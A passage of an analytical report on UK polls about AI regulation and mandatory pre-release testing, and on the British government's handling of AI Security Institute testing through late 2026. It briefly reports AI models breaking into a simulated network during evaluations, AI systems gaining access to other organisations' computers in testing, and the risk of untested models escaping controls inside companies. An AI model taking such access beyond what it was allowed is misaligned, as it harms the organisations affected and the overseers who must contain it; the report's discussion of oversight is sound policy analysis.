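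| Statement or proposal | Response |
|---|---|
| AI products should not be rolled out until proved safe, even if this slows things down | 89% agreed |
| AI should be regulated independently | 89% called this important |
| Government or regulators can halt the use and distribution of AI found to cause harm | 89% in favour |
| Government or regulators can remove harmful tools from public access | 85% in favour |
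| Mandatory safety testing | 82% in favour |
| Ethical or social concerns can justify limiting or banning some uses of AI, including economically useful ones | Almost three-quarters agreed |
| Keeping up with other countries on AI is important, even if this means lighter rules | 38% agreed |

The halting power scored 89% in this poll, close to the 88% for a similar power in NatCen's probability sample a year earlier. The match is reassuring about the poll's sample but not conclusive, because the wording differed and scores this high leave little room for results to vary between samples.

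The 82% figure is the institute's most direct evidence on testing, because "mandatory" means a company could not refuse. It does not show who would run the tests or whether they would come before release. ControlAI also reports 82% support for mandatory testing by the AI Security Institute, but that result comes from a different question and sample.

More people agreed that AI products should be proved safe before rollout than supported mandatory testing. At least 7% of the sample agreed with the first but did not support the second, although it is hard to see how a company could prove a product safe without testing it. Some may have liked the principle but not the legal compulsion. Others may have agreed because the statement sounded sensible, without thinking about how it would be carried out. The 82% support for mandatory testing is the better guide for a minister deciding whether to make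 testing compulsory.

### Safety, speed and other countries

In the poll, 89% of respondents agreed with a statement about accepting delay in exchange for safety, while 38% agreed with one about accepting lighter rules to keep up with other countries.

Only 38% agreed with the second statement, so respondents were not just agreeing with everything, although a habit of saying yes may still have raised both results somewhat. Since 89% and 38% add up to 127%, at least 27% of respondents agreed with both statements. These people wanted companies to hold AI products back until someone had proved them safe, and also thought it important to keep up with other countries even if that meant lighter rules. The two views don't strictly contradict each other, but a government would struggle to satisfy both.

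Parker takes the 38% who agreed as evidence that the public puts safety and accountability ahead of international competition. That is probably right, but the other 62% will include people who were neutral or didn't know, as well as people who disagreed. For another statement, she reports the share who disagreed instead. Fewer than a quarter disagreed that the government should prioritise British AI companies, even if that meant not using more powerful foreign products. If many people were neutral, well under half may have agreed. The institute favours stricter regulation and Parker's article argues for it, so the full set of answers to each statement would be more informative than only the share who agreed or disagreed.

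In ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), a report on a poll of British adults, the policy analyst Ayesha Bhatti describes about as much support for keeping the UK at the frontier of AI innovation as for developing AI responsibly. ITIF is an American think tank generally wary of new technology regulation, so it too had a position to promote. The two polls are still compatible, because someone can want Britain to stay at the frontier and also expect companies to prove a product safe first. Support for waiting looks very high when the drawback is slower progress, and it might be lower if the question named something people would have to go without.

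### "An independent regulator with enforcement powers"

CIR Magazine and TechRound both reported the 89% support for independent regulation as support for a regulator with enforcement powers. Their wording was almost identical, so it probably came from the institute's announcement.

Parker reports that only 1% of respondents said independent regulation was "not at all" important. The rest don't necessarily want a new body, since they could have been thinking of the regulators that already oversee medicines, broadcasting or personal data, each dealing with AI in its own field. Their answers also don't show which powers they think a regulator should have.

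Independent regulation and the power to halt harmful AI each had 89% support, so at least 78% of respondents must have favoured both.

"Enforcement powers" can include fining a company, searching its offices or refusing it a licence, as well as halting a product. The published results don't show how many people would support any of those other powers, but a reader who saw only the press reports could easily assume that 89% would.

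Support for a specific new body may be lower. In March 2023, Public First asked about 2,000 UK adults whether they would support a new government agency to regulate AI models, similar to the one that regulates medicines. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute report that 62% said they would. The 27-point gap between this and the 89% figures can't be attributed to any one cause, because Public First asked more than two years earlier and called the body a government agency. But its question compared the agency to a medicines regulator, which decides whether a drug may go on sale, so 62% is probably a better estimate than 89% of how many people wanted that kind of regulator for AI in 2023.

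## YouGov and campaign-commissioned polls in the UK

Campaign groups and charities paid for many of the British polls that asked about compulsory testing, licensing or bans on some kinds of AI. A sponsor picks the proposals and decides which answers to publicise, so a result is easier to trust when polls for sponsors with different aims agree on it. YouGov also runs its own polls about AI.

### ControlAI's poll of January 2025

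ControlAI campaigns for laws on the most powerful AI systems, especially superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults online for the group on 16 and 17 January 2025. ControlAI published the results with a short description of each proposal, but did not publish the questions respondents read.

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| A "safety regime", which TIME describes as a law making developers prove safety before release | 87% |
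| Mandatory testing of advanced models by AISI | 82% |
| Legal accountability for companies whose AI does harm | 82% |
| Monitoring of large compute clusters, the banks of chips that train AI | 76% |
| A ban on AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
| AISI becomes a regulator | 74% |
| Licensing | 71% |
| A ban on AI that could repeatedly improve itself | 63% |
| A ban on smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

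Support fell by 27 points from the top of the list to the bottom. The margin of error on each figure is at most about 2 points before weighting, so respondents distinguished between the proposals. At least 11% supported mandatory testing but not licensing, and at least 22% supported testing but not a ban on smarter-than-human AI.

ControlAI wants all of these measures. The published results don't show how respondents would have rated a rival programme, such as lighter rules to attract investment, and some might have approved of both.

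The poll did include one comparison, between what ControlAI calls "the current unregulated approach" and a government-supervised framework designed to prevent dangers. ControlAI reports that respondents decisively preferred the second but gives no percentage. If the question used the same language, it was loaded, because few people would choose "unregulated" over a framework designed to keep them safe. It would also have been inaccurate, because AI companies in Britain already have to obey data protection and consumer law.

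YouGov had asked about superintelligence for the same sponsor in October 2023. According to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), 60% thought public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging. Fifteen months later, the same share supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. The two polls used different wording, but they provide no evidence that support for a ban was growing.

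### A regulator that few people know

TIME links the 74% to the Labour Party's pledge, before the 2024 election, to put AISI into law and let it act as a regulator. Many people who supported this probably knew little or nothing about the institute.

The best evidence comes from *UK Compass* (Diffusion and CPS Insights, 2026), a study of British attitudes to AI that used a YouGov survey. Between 27 November and 19 December 2025, YouGov asked 2,911 adults how favourably they viewed various institutions and public figures. For AISI, 54% expressed no opinion, more than for any other institution listed. Its net score, the favourable share minus the unfavourable share, was −8. If the remaining 46% all held either a favourable or an unfavourable view, about 19% viewed the institute favourably and 27% unfavourably.

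The share of people with no opinion of AISI doesn't exactly match the share who have never heard of it. Some might know the name but not what the institute does, and others might never have heard of it but still give an opinion based on the words "AI" and "Security". A direct question would measure awareness. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) notes that one such question in Australia found only 9% had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute.

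The ControlAI result and the favourability score are compatible, because the first measures support for giving AISI new powers and the second measures opinion of AISI as it exists. If the two samples held the same opinions, at least 28% of the public would want to give regulatory powers to an institute they had no opinion about. AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute in January 2025, which may also have raised support, since people who had never heard of it could tell from the name that it worked on safety. The 74% is therefore good evidence that people want some public body for AI safety to have legal powers, but weak evidence that they trust AISI in particular.

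Independent regulators scored +26, the highest of any institution in the survey. Diffusion and CPS Insights conclude that the public strongly prefers an independent regulator to AISI in its present form, but respondents didn't choose between the two. They rated independent regulators as a general category, which might have made them think of food inspectors or Ofcom, and separately rated AISI, an obscure institute.

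The two organisations also attribute AISI's low score more to obscurity than to hostility. But obscurity would pull a score towards zero without making it negative, so something else must explain why people with an opinion leaned against the institute. Distrust of government is a plausible explanation, since 80% of the same sample distrusted the government's ability to control AI.

### Testing for harms before release

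The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed, commissioned a poll that asked more directly about pre-release testing. Savanta (2026) interviewed 2,204 UK adults online between 6 and 9 March 2026. The foundation's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that 78% agreed AI companies should have to test for AI-related harms before releasing products, and 82% wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe by design.

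Unlike most of the earlier British questions, the testing statement covered both whether testing should be mandatory and when it should happen. It did not specify that the testing should be independent, so a law that made every company test its own products and keep the results private would satisfy it. The foundation wants the law to require companies to evaluate and safeguard their models before release, so the poll closely matched its campaign.

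The foundation's press release first applies the 82% to "uncensored" AI systems, meaning those without the usual safeguards against producing illegal material, but later applies it to AI systems in general. The difference matters if someone uses the figure to argue for a particular law, because rules for all AI would also cover an app that suggests recipes. The survey may also have mentioned child abuse before asking about testing, which would have given respondents an unusually strong reason to agree.

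Other child protection and online safety campaigns have found similar support. The NSPCC's *Over three quarters of the UK public want child safety checks* (2025) draws on a Savanta survey of 3,356 people in June 2024 about new generative AI products. The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *UK public want social media platforms to be safe by design* reports that 75% of respondents believed AI chatbots must be fully safe by design before anyone can use them.

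No current chatbot is fully safe, so a law that literally required full safety would shut them all down. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* (2026) reports that about half of Britons use AI every week, so some of the 75% who support this standard are probably using chatbots that fail it. They may have understood "fully safe" to mean something like "as safe as a new car", which has known faults but has passed official tests.

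### Government powers or company promises

*UK Compass* also includes six questions that made people choose between two policies, which should reduce the effect of people's tendency to agree with statements. In one, the choice was between trusting leading AI companies to manage safety voluntarily and giving government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems. Seventy-eight percent chose government powers, 10% chose the companies and 11% were not sure. Forty-four percent strongly preferred government powers, and 2% strongly preferred company control.

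Respondents did not pick the more protective answer every time by such margins:

| Issue | More protective option | Less protective option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers over risky AI | 78% | 10% | 11% |
| Copyright and AI training | 70% | 17% | 14% |
| Dependence on American AI | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| Children's use of AI tools | 67% | 23% | 11% |
| A national digital ID | 51% | 35% | 14% |
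| Sharing anonymised NHS data with companies | 48% | 41% | 11% |

The close result on NHS data, where the less protective option promised new treatments, suggests that people were weighing the options. On oversight, the alternative was just to trust the companies, and the protective option had no stated downside. The 78% is therefore clearer evidence of opposition to self-regulation than of what people would give up for government oversight.

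The report labels this question "Independent AI Oversight", but the powers would belong to government. Since 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, at least 58% must have held that view and still wanted it to have the power to halt AI systems. In focus groups the following April, one policy researcher reconciled the two views by arguing that only government can make rules, so people have to demand that it become capable of making them.

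In the same survey, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, while 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. Diffusion and CPS Insights present the 85% as the latest point in a rising trend, following the Ada Lovelace Institute's 62% and 72%, and also cite the institute's 89% from late 2025. But the 62% and 72% measure comfort, and the 89% comes from a different question, so these figures can't be used to measure how much demand for laws has grown.

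The survey oversampled people from ethnic minorities and marginal constituencies, so weighting widened its margin of error from about 1.9 points to 2.7. Weighting had a similar effect in Pew Research Center's tests.

### AI in health care

Health care offers a more concrete trade-off, because people know what it is like to wait for a test result. The Health Foundation, a charity that studies health and care, surveyed 8,000 people aged 16 and over between July and October 2025. It asked which of two considerations was more important when using AI in health care. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports these splits:

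- 72% chose a lot of evidence that AI tools work, and 28% chose having the tools quickly.
- 71% chose strict rules and regulations, and 29% chose encouraging companies to develop AI in the UK.
- 70% chose a human check on an AI tool's output, and 30% chose getting test results as fast as possible.

More than two-thirds of respondents accepted a wait for test results. These majorities are smaller than the 89% who favoured putting safety before speed in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, as one would expect when the question specifies the delay instead of leaving it vague.

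When the survey asked people to choose between fast health advice and always getting advice from a person, 45% chose speed, so the preference for human involvement was not absolute.

In King's College London's poll *Use of AI in healthcare*, 76% wanted AI tools for patient care to have official approval and regulation, even if this slowed their adoption. Only 17% thought doctors should be free to choose tools without approval. Requiring approval is close to licensing a product, yet support was as high as for several milder proposals in other polls. People may find approval easy to accept in healthcare because medicines already need it.

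In September 2026 the Health Foundation published *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care*, which combined polling with workshops where people discussed the subject at length. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* describes the workshops, held in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff in March and April 2026. The 78 participants put accuracy first and expected AI tools to be at least as good as the relevant clinician. They accepted lighter requirements for low-risk uses such as administration, and wanted regulators to be able to step in if problems emerged later.

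The workshops had 78 participants, too few to estimate national percentages. But the workshops show that people can still prefer safety over speed after several hours of discussion, and that those who do don't necessarily want every AI product to pass the same test.

Support for testing medical AI may not carry over fully to frontier models. A hospital can test a tool that reads breast scans on patients whose diagnoses are already known, and count its mistakes. A frontier model can write software, give legal advice or help with chemistry, so no single score would show whether it is safe. Someone who wants proof that a scan reader works might feel less strongly about a test that could check for only some of a frontier model's dangers.

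### When the price is letting China lead

The most important contrary evidence comes from a 2024 poll of just over 2,000 UK adults, which Public First conducted with the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of ITIF. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024) reports that 56% agreed that policymakers should move cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. But 68% also wanted companies to disclose details about their models, including their safety testing, and 70% wanted to make companies legally liable for harm.

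At least 24% of respondents must have both supported disclosure and agreed with caution. These views are compatible, because a person can want Parliament to make companies publish their test results and to take care over the drafting. The 56% also comes from a statement that few people would object to, and people's tendency to agree with survey statements inflates support for caution just as it inflates support for regulation. Still, the result suggests that a large majority for a safety measure is not necessarily a demand for immediate legislation.

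Respondents to the same poll had to choose between two goals for the UK. One was to stay at the technological frontier, developing AI rapidly to ensure that Britain had the world's most powerful systems. The other was to develop AI responsibly, even if this meant slowing down and letting countries such as China take the lead. Responsible development led by 43% to 39%, with 18% unsure. The margin of error on that lead is also about 4 points, so the result was close to a tie.

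ITIF's press release on the 2024 poll left out China and presented the choice as one between responsibility and speed. But respondents were also deciding whether they would accept China being ahead. One 76-year-old woman who chose the frontier wrote that China was already far too powerful. The press release's description therefore makes the British public look far more evenly split over safety and speed than it was. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked about a delay without mentioning a rival, 89% put safety first.

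Respondents seem to have found the choice difficult, because when Public First showed them arguments for each side, they agreed about equally with both. The split also cut across political parties and demographic groups, so it doesn't look like an ordinary disagreement between left and right.

Later polls have leaned more towards safety, but none of the questions described here repeated this one. In the late-2025 poll that Parker describes, 38% accepted lighter rules to keep up with other countries, which is close to the 39% who chose the frontier in 2024, although the question was quite different. The Health Foundation found 71% in favour of strict rules, but its question covered only health care and weighed those rules against encouraging British development, a milder sacrifice than falling behind China. The 43–39 split is therefore still the best available estimate of how Britons choose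 when caution would let a rival take the lead.

### YouGov's own questions in 2026

After AI systems had gained access to other organisations' computers during testing, YouGov also asked about rules that might prevent such incidents. It found that 64% supported legal liability for companies, 61% stricter government regulation of AI testing practices, 42% independent third-party auditing before deployment, and 24% industry self-regulation and voluntary codes.

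The 61% does not measure support for mandatory testing, because the question was about testing that had gone wrong. A respondent might have wanted the government to make companies isolate their models properly during testing, just as a laboratory has to contain the viruses it studies. A law could require that without requiring companies to test their models before release.

The 42% figure is more relevant here, because an outside audit before deployment is a form of independent testing. It is about half the 82% who supported mandatory testing by AISI in ControlAI's poll. The format may explain much of the gap. If respondents were ticking measures from a list, someone could leave auditing out because stricter government regulation seemed to cover it. "Third-party auditing" is also business jargon, and some respondents may have taken it to mean financial auditing. The 42% suggests that independent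 auditing isn't the first remedy that comes to mind, but it doesn't show that most Britons oppose outside checks.

YouGov's *Thinking about the development of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asked 4,668 adults in Great Britain on 19 February which view was closest to their own, and they split 79%, 8% and 13%. The opening of the question mentions AI's development but no law, test or regulator, so the 79% is not by itself evidence of support for any of them.

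On 10 September 2026, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect. On 25 September, it asked how much confidence they had in AI companies to control their models and prevent their use in hacking. YouGov also published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* that month, after a week of public warnings about the technology. In October, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons were not fans of the large AI companies.

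People who worry about AI or distrust AI companies might support testing and want a regulator to inspect the companies, or they might want the companies' products banned because they think no regulator could keep up.

Not every proposal to restrain AI has the support of a large majority of Britons. In YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK* (2026), 47% supported a tax on work done by AI and 20% opposed it. Support was between 55% and 58% among Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters, but 34% among Reform UK voters, who were almost evenly divided.

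### The same proposals under different sponsors

Two proposals appear in more than one of these polls with similar wording, so comparing the results gives a rough idea of how much the sponsor and format affect them.

| Proposal | ControlAI, 2025 | Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | YouGov, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies are legally liable for harm | 82% | 70% | 64% |
| Someone monitors large data centres or AI chips | 76% | 63% | – |

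ControlAI's poll gives the highest available estimates of support for both proposals, 12 to 18 points above the others. This doesn't prove that its questions were slanted, because the other polls were worded differently. Public First let people answer that a policy wasn't necessary now but might be later, and anyone who chose that answer didn't count as a supporter. YouGov asked about liability in connection with particular incidents.

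Question format seems to have mattered even more for the pace of development. ControlAI reports that 73% favoured halting the "quick development" of superintelligence. In the 2024 poll, 40% wanted to slow the development of advanced AI, 35% wanted to keep the current pace and 10% wanted to speed it up. People who were uneasy about speed but didn't want a sharp change could choose the current pace in 2024. If ControlAI's question offered no such answer, many of them would have ended up in the 73%.

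Support for a ban on superintelligence also depends on what the ban would cover. ControlAI found 60% in favour in both of its polls. In the 2024 poll, 51% thought trying to create a superintelligence was a bad idea and 21% thought it was a good one, but only 17% wanted an immediate ban on new AI research. The results therefore don't support a claim that most people want AI research to stop.

The evidence that people oppose leaving safety to companies is much stronger. Only 10% chose voluntary company control in *UK Compass*, and 24% favoured self-regulation in YouGov's poll. In ControlAI's poll, 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. *UK Compass* also reports that a majority in a survey by the Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos thought government, not companies, should be primarily responsible for ensuring AI is safe. That survey is the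 basis of *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025). The institute wants Britain to adopt AI faster, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of companies.

Three polls also found support for compulsory testing, at 82% in ControlAI's, 82% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's and 78% in the Internet Watch Foundation's. All three sponsors want stricter rules, so their agreement is less persuasive than if an industry group had found the same. ControlAI asked about testing by AISI, the Internet Watch Foundation asked about testing by the companies, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's published result names no tester. The polls are therefore stronger evidence that Britons want compulsory testing than that they want independent testing.

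Several other figures each come from a single question. Only ControlAI asked about making AISI a regulator or licensing AI developers in general. YouGov was alone in finding minority support for independent auditing. Pollsters could test that result cheaply by asking half of a new sample to pick from YouGov's list and the other half whether they support or oppose each measure on it.

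## What UK governments have done about mandatory testing

No British government has made AI testing mandatory. Since 2023, ministers have relied on a public institute that tests models with their developers' permission. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the most powerful models. In two polls in 2025, 82% of adults supported mandatory testing. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued that a legal duty to test would do more harm than good.

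### An institute that has to ask

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Sunak thought it was too early to legislate on a technology the state did not yet understand, so his government hired scientists for the institute but gave it no legal powers. At the summit, leading developers agreed that governments could test new models before release. The agreement was not legally binding, and a company that broke it faced no penalty.

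Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a Commons committee soon found the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing, which was supposed to be a focus of its work. The MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access. Publicity was almost the only sanction available. It might worry a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but probably not one that gives its models away.

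### The bill that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Ministers then planned a short bill that would have required those companies to give the government's AI Safety Institute their models for testing. The bill would have made the testing agreed at Bletchley mandatory.

The bill never appeared. Ministers delayed it in 2025, reportedly to align with the new Trump administration, and then considered a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Combining the two made a quick law less likely, because disputes over copyright could now delay the testing requirement. In February 2025 the government also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

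In December 2025 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, ruled out an all-encompassing AI bill. That did not strictly break the manifesto promise, which was for rules on a few companies rather than a general AI law, and the government could still have passed a short act on testing. But the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's bills for the new session, contained no AI bill of either kind. Its AI measure was a set of powers to relax existing rules on companies for trials.

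On 4 June a member of the House of Lords criticised the government's caution in a debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker said ministers were legislating on cybersecurity across the economy but had "hesitated" over a similar approach to AI safety. The speaker thought they feared impeding growth and pointed to Europe as a warning. Another part of the explanation was that private companies develop AI, whereas early nuclear technology was developed in government laboratories, where the state can order safety tests without passing a law.

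### What AISI can and cannot do

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists and a budget of £80 million a year. It can ask a developer for a model, test it, tell the developer and ministers what it found, and publish the results. It can't force a developer to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release.

The institute's tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, show how much it can learn when a company cooperates. It reported on 1 December 2026 that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026) reported in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* that this took five hours. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken in. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, which many criminals could afford.

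The result needs careful interpretation because the network had no staff defending it, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. A real company with a competent security team would be harder to break into. The testers also ran the models with their safeguards off, so an ordinary customer making the same requests might have got a refusal.

Testing models without safeguards is also the best example of what AISI gains from voluntary access. It shows what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards or stole it. An outside researcher with a paid subscription couldn't run that test, because only the developer can switch the safeguards off. A testing law that gave AISI only the public version could leave the institute knowing less than it does now.

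The same case shows the limits of voluntary testing. AISI concluded that its results supported OpenAI's own decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. If the two had disagreed, AISI could have published a warning, but OpenAI could have gone ahead anyway. The company's consent matters most when the institute finds something the company doesn't want to hear.

### The security measures of October 2026

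Ministers sounded more open to new laws in September 2026. On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. Three days later, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that members of the Lords had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

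The UK's existing framework for AI is a collection of laws on subjects such as data protection, product safety, competition and employment, none of which was written with frontier models in mind. A government spokesperson said that nobody should assume this framework would always be sufficient (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In a letter on 23 September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

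The measures followed on 12 October. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, announced that:

- AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.
- The government would extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own computer systems.
- Officials were planning how to respond if AI agents, which act with little human supervision, caused serious harm.
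- Ministers would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for instance so that organisations report near misses.
- The government would explore how British expertise in hardware could help check claims about how companies develop and run AI.

Nothing on the list required developers to submit models for testing. Narayan told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. But he also disclosed that ministers had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" for AISI to models before release. He didn't explain why that access was in doubt. Because it has to negotiate for access, the UK government still relies on the companies, and apparently on the US government too.

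In the Cabinet Office announcement *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks. Most of the public would probably agree with him, but a developer who ignored this advice would not have broken any law on testing.

In his speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) gave a historical reason for putting expertise before legislation. He recalled that Parliament's early laws on child labour had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, at first just four people for thousands of mills. Narayan is right that a testing law would be useless without people who could run the tests. But the factory inspectors also had a legal right to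 enter a mill without the owner's consent. AISI has far more than four experts but no such right, so the comparison supports Byrne's case for legislation at least as well as it supports Narayan's.

### A testing power in the cyber bill?

On 19 October, a week after the announcement, the government proposed an amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an act) and a consultation with industry would follow.

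Smith (2026) read the amendment very differently in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, arguing that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to test their own models and punish those that refused. The bill covers critical suppliers, which could include an AI developer if an energy company or a data centre used its model.

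Smith, who opposes the clause, was warning about the most ministers could do with it, while the government described what it wanted to do. Both accounts may be accurate, because ministers often ask for broad powers and promise to use them narrowly. How far the power reaches in practice would depend on the secondary legislation.

Even on Smith's reading, the clause falls short of the mandatory testing that people supported in polls. It would apply only once an essential service used a model, so a model could be on sale for months before a power company adopted it and brought its developer within the law. The clause would presumably not cover a chatbot that gave dangerous advice to teenagers if no essential service relied on it. The phrase "require developers to test their models" could also allow developers to do the testing themselves, with no independent check. Still, the clause matters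 to the argument that followed, because it suggests the government did not think British law was powerless over foreign developers.

### "Guardrails for growth"

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report praises AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but points out that it is "not a regulator". The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee is cross-party, but Labour MPs hold seven of its 11 seats, so the criticism came largely from the government's own side.

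The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework. Four of them concern testing directly:

| Gap | What can happen now | What a law could add |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | A developer refuses to give AISI a model | A power to demand it |
| Independent verification | A developer makes safety claims that no outsider has checked | A check by someone else |
| Evidence before release | A developer releases a model without showing that it is safe | A duty to produce evidence first |
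| Power to stop | AISI finds a serious danger and the release goes ahead | A power to restrict or halt the model |

Filling one gap would not fill the others. If Parliament gave AISI a right of access to every new frontier model but no power to block a release, a developer could still release a model that the institute had found gave useful help with a biological weapon. If the institute could block releases but had no right of access, it would know only about the dangers that developers chose to show it.

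The list also includes the lack of agreed definitions of harm and acceptable risk, which may be the hardest item to fix. A regulator can't fail a model without knowing what counts as failing. In the case of the OpenAI tests, it would need to know whether a model should stay off the market because it can break into a hardened network that nobody is defending. It might say yes because many small firms have nobody watching their systems at night, or no because the same ability lets those firms find their weaknesses before a criminal does. Parliament, or someone acting for it, would have to decide.

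Three more of the gaps arise outside ordinary product launches. Developers can use a powerful model inside the company before anyone else sees it, and an untested model could escape its controls there. Developers also don't have to report incidents. Finally, they can publish a model's weights. Publication can't be reversed, so testing an open-weight model after release is too late to stop people from obtaining it.

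The committee's summary does not name a body to hold the new powers. It leaves final decisions about acceptable risk to the government, which would be accountable to Parliament and advised by researchers. Under that arrangement, an independent regulator could apply limits that Parliament had set. But a minister could also make the decisions, and British respondents have tended to prefer independent bodies to government ones.

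The summary also cites no polls. On public attitudes, the committee argues that Britain will gain from AI only if people use it, that they won't use it if they don't trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged trust. The link between trust and use looks weaker than the committee suggests, since YouGov found that about half of Britons use AI every week although many of them dislike the companies behind it. The link may be stronger for hospitals and councils, which answer to the public for the tools they choose. The committee could have made a more direct argument by citing surveys that show voters want compulsory testing.

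By convention, the government replies to a select committee's report within two months, so this reply is due by mid-January 2027. Reynolds gave an early response on television.

### Would a testing duty cost Britain access?

Reynolds argued on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. If it did, he said, American and Chinese developers could decide that Britain wasn't worth the trouble, and the country might find that it had "lost access to the frontier models".

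Losing access to frontier AI would harm Britain, because the government's own cyber programme depends on it. In two pilots, the programme found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses in 548 collections of government code across 18 departments. If a testing law left British defenders with last year's models while attackers overseas had the newest ones, Britain would be less safe.

How likely a developer is to leave Britain over a mandatory test depends on what it would have to give up. In an invented example, a company earns £500 million a year in Britain, and the test takes three weeks and costs it £1 million in staff time. A company in anything like that position would not leave over the test alone. It might leave if it feared that the regulator would leak its secrets, that a failed test would expose it to lawsuits, or that thirty other countries would copy the law and each demand a separate test.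 A British law could reduce these fears by protecting confidential information, setting a deadline for the tester and accepting results from trusted bodies abroad.

Companies that already give AISI their models would also lose less from a legal duty to do so than companies that don't, because the duty might change little in the weeks before a launch. That makes it less likely that many companies would leave the UK, although a company that is happy to share its models voluntarily may still object strongly to doing so under threat of a fine.

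Smith cites research in which the Centre for the Governance of AI found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. She presents this as proof that regulation is already keeping models from British users.

The numbers only weakly support Reynolds's argument. Britain had no testing duty, so such a duty can't explain its 7%. The EU does impose legal duties on the developers of the most powerful models, and its figure was 4 points higher. If similar duties had a similar effect in Britain, about four more releases in every hundred would arrive late or not at all. That would inconvenience some businesses, but it would fall far short of cutting Britain off from frontier models.

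The effect could be worse than that for two reasons. The EU has about 450 million people and the UK about 69 million, so a developer that accepts European rules might not accept identical British ones. A count of releases also gives every model equal weight. If the four missing models included the best one for finding security flaws, the loss would be much greater than 4% suggests. On the other hand, the figures combine models that were never released with models that were released late, and a two-week delay is a small drawback if a test finds something serious.

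None of the main British polls asked whether people would still want mandatory testing if it meant the newest models came to Britain late, the trade-off Reynolds described. They asked instead about slower progress, lighter rules and letting China lead. The Ada Lovelace Institute's statement about putting British AI companies ahead of more powerful foreign products came closest, but the benefit in that statement was national pride, not safety.

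### Could one country pass such a law?

Reynolds also said that no single country could pass a law of this kind on its own. Taken literally, that is wrong, because Parliament can ban the sale of untested models in Britain wherever they are developed, just as it can with untested cars. If Smith is right, the government's own amendment to the cyber bill would apply to developers anywhere in the world.

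*UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. He presumably meant that one country's law wouldn't remove the danger. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks testing would make AI safe, since attackers abroad could still use untested models against Britain.

But few laws remove a danger completely, and Byrne's argument doesn't depend on this one doing so. According to Constantin, Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Hospitals, banks and parents would then at least know whether someone independent had examined the product they were using. Developers would also have a reason to fix faults before launch, and those fixes would benefit customers in other countries.

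Byrne's answer works less well for models that nobody sells. His committee noted that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models. Parliament could ban a British company from building an untested model into its products, but it could do much less about a student who downloads one at home. A law on sales would therefore cover most businesses and ordinary customers but miss many of the people who most want to misuse AI.

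Reynolds thought that having rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. The European figure of 11% suggests that Britain doesn't have to choose between the two, because developers have kept releasing most of their models in a market with legal duties. It is still uncertain how strict a law Britain could pass before they stopped.

### Would a regulator damage AISI?

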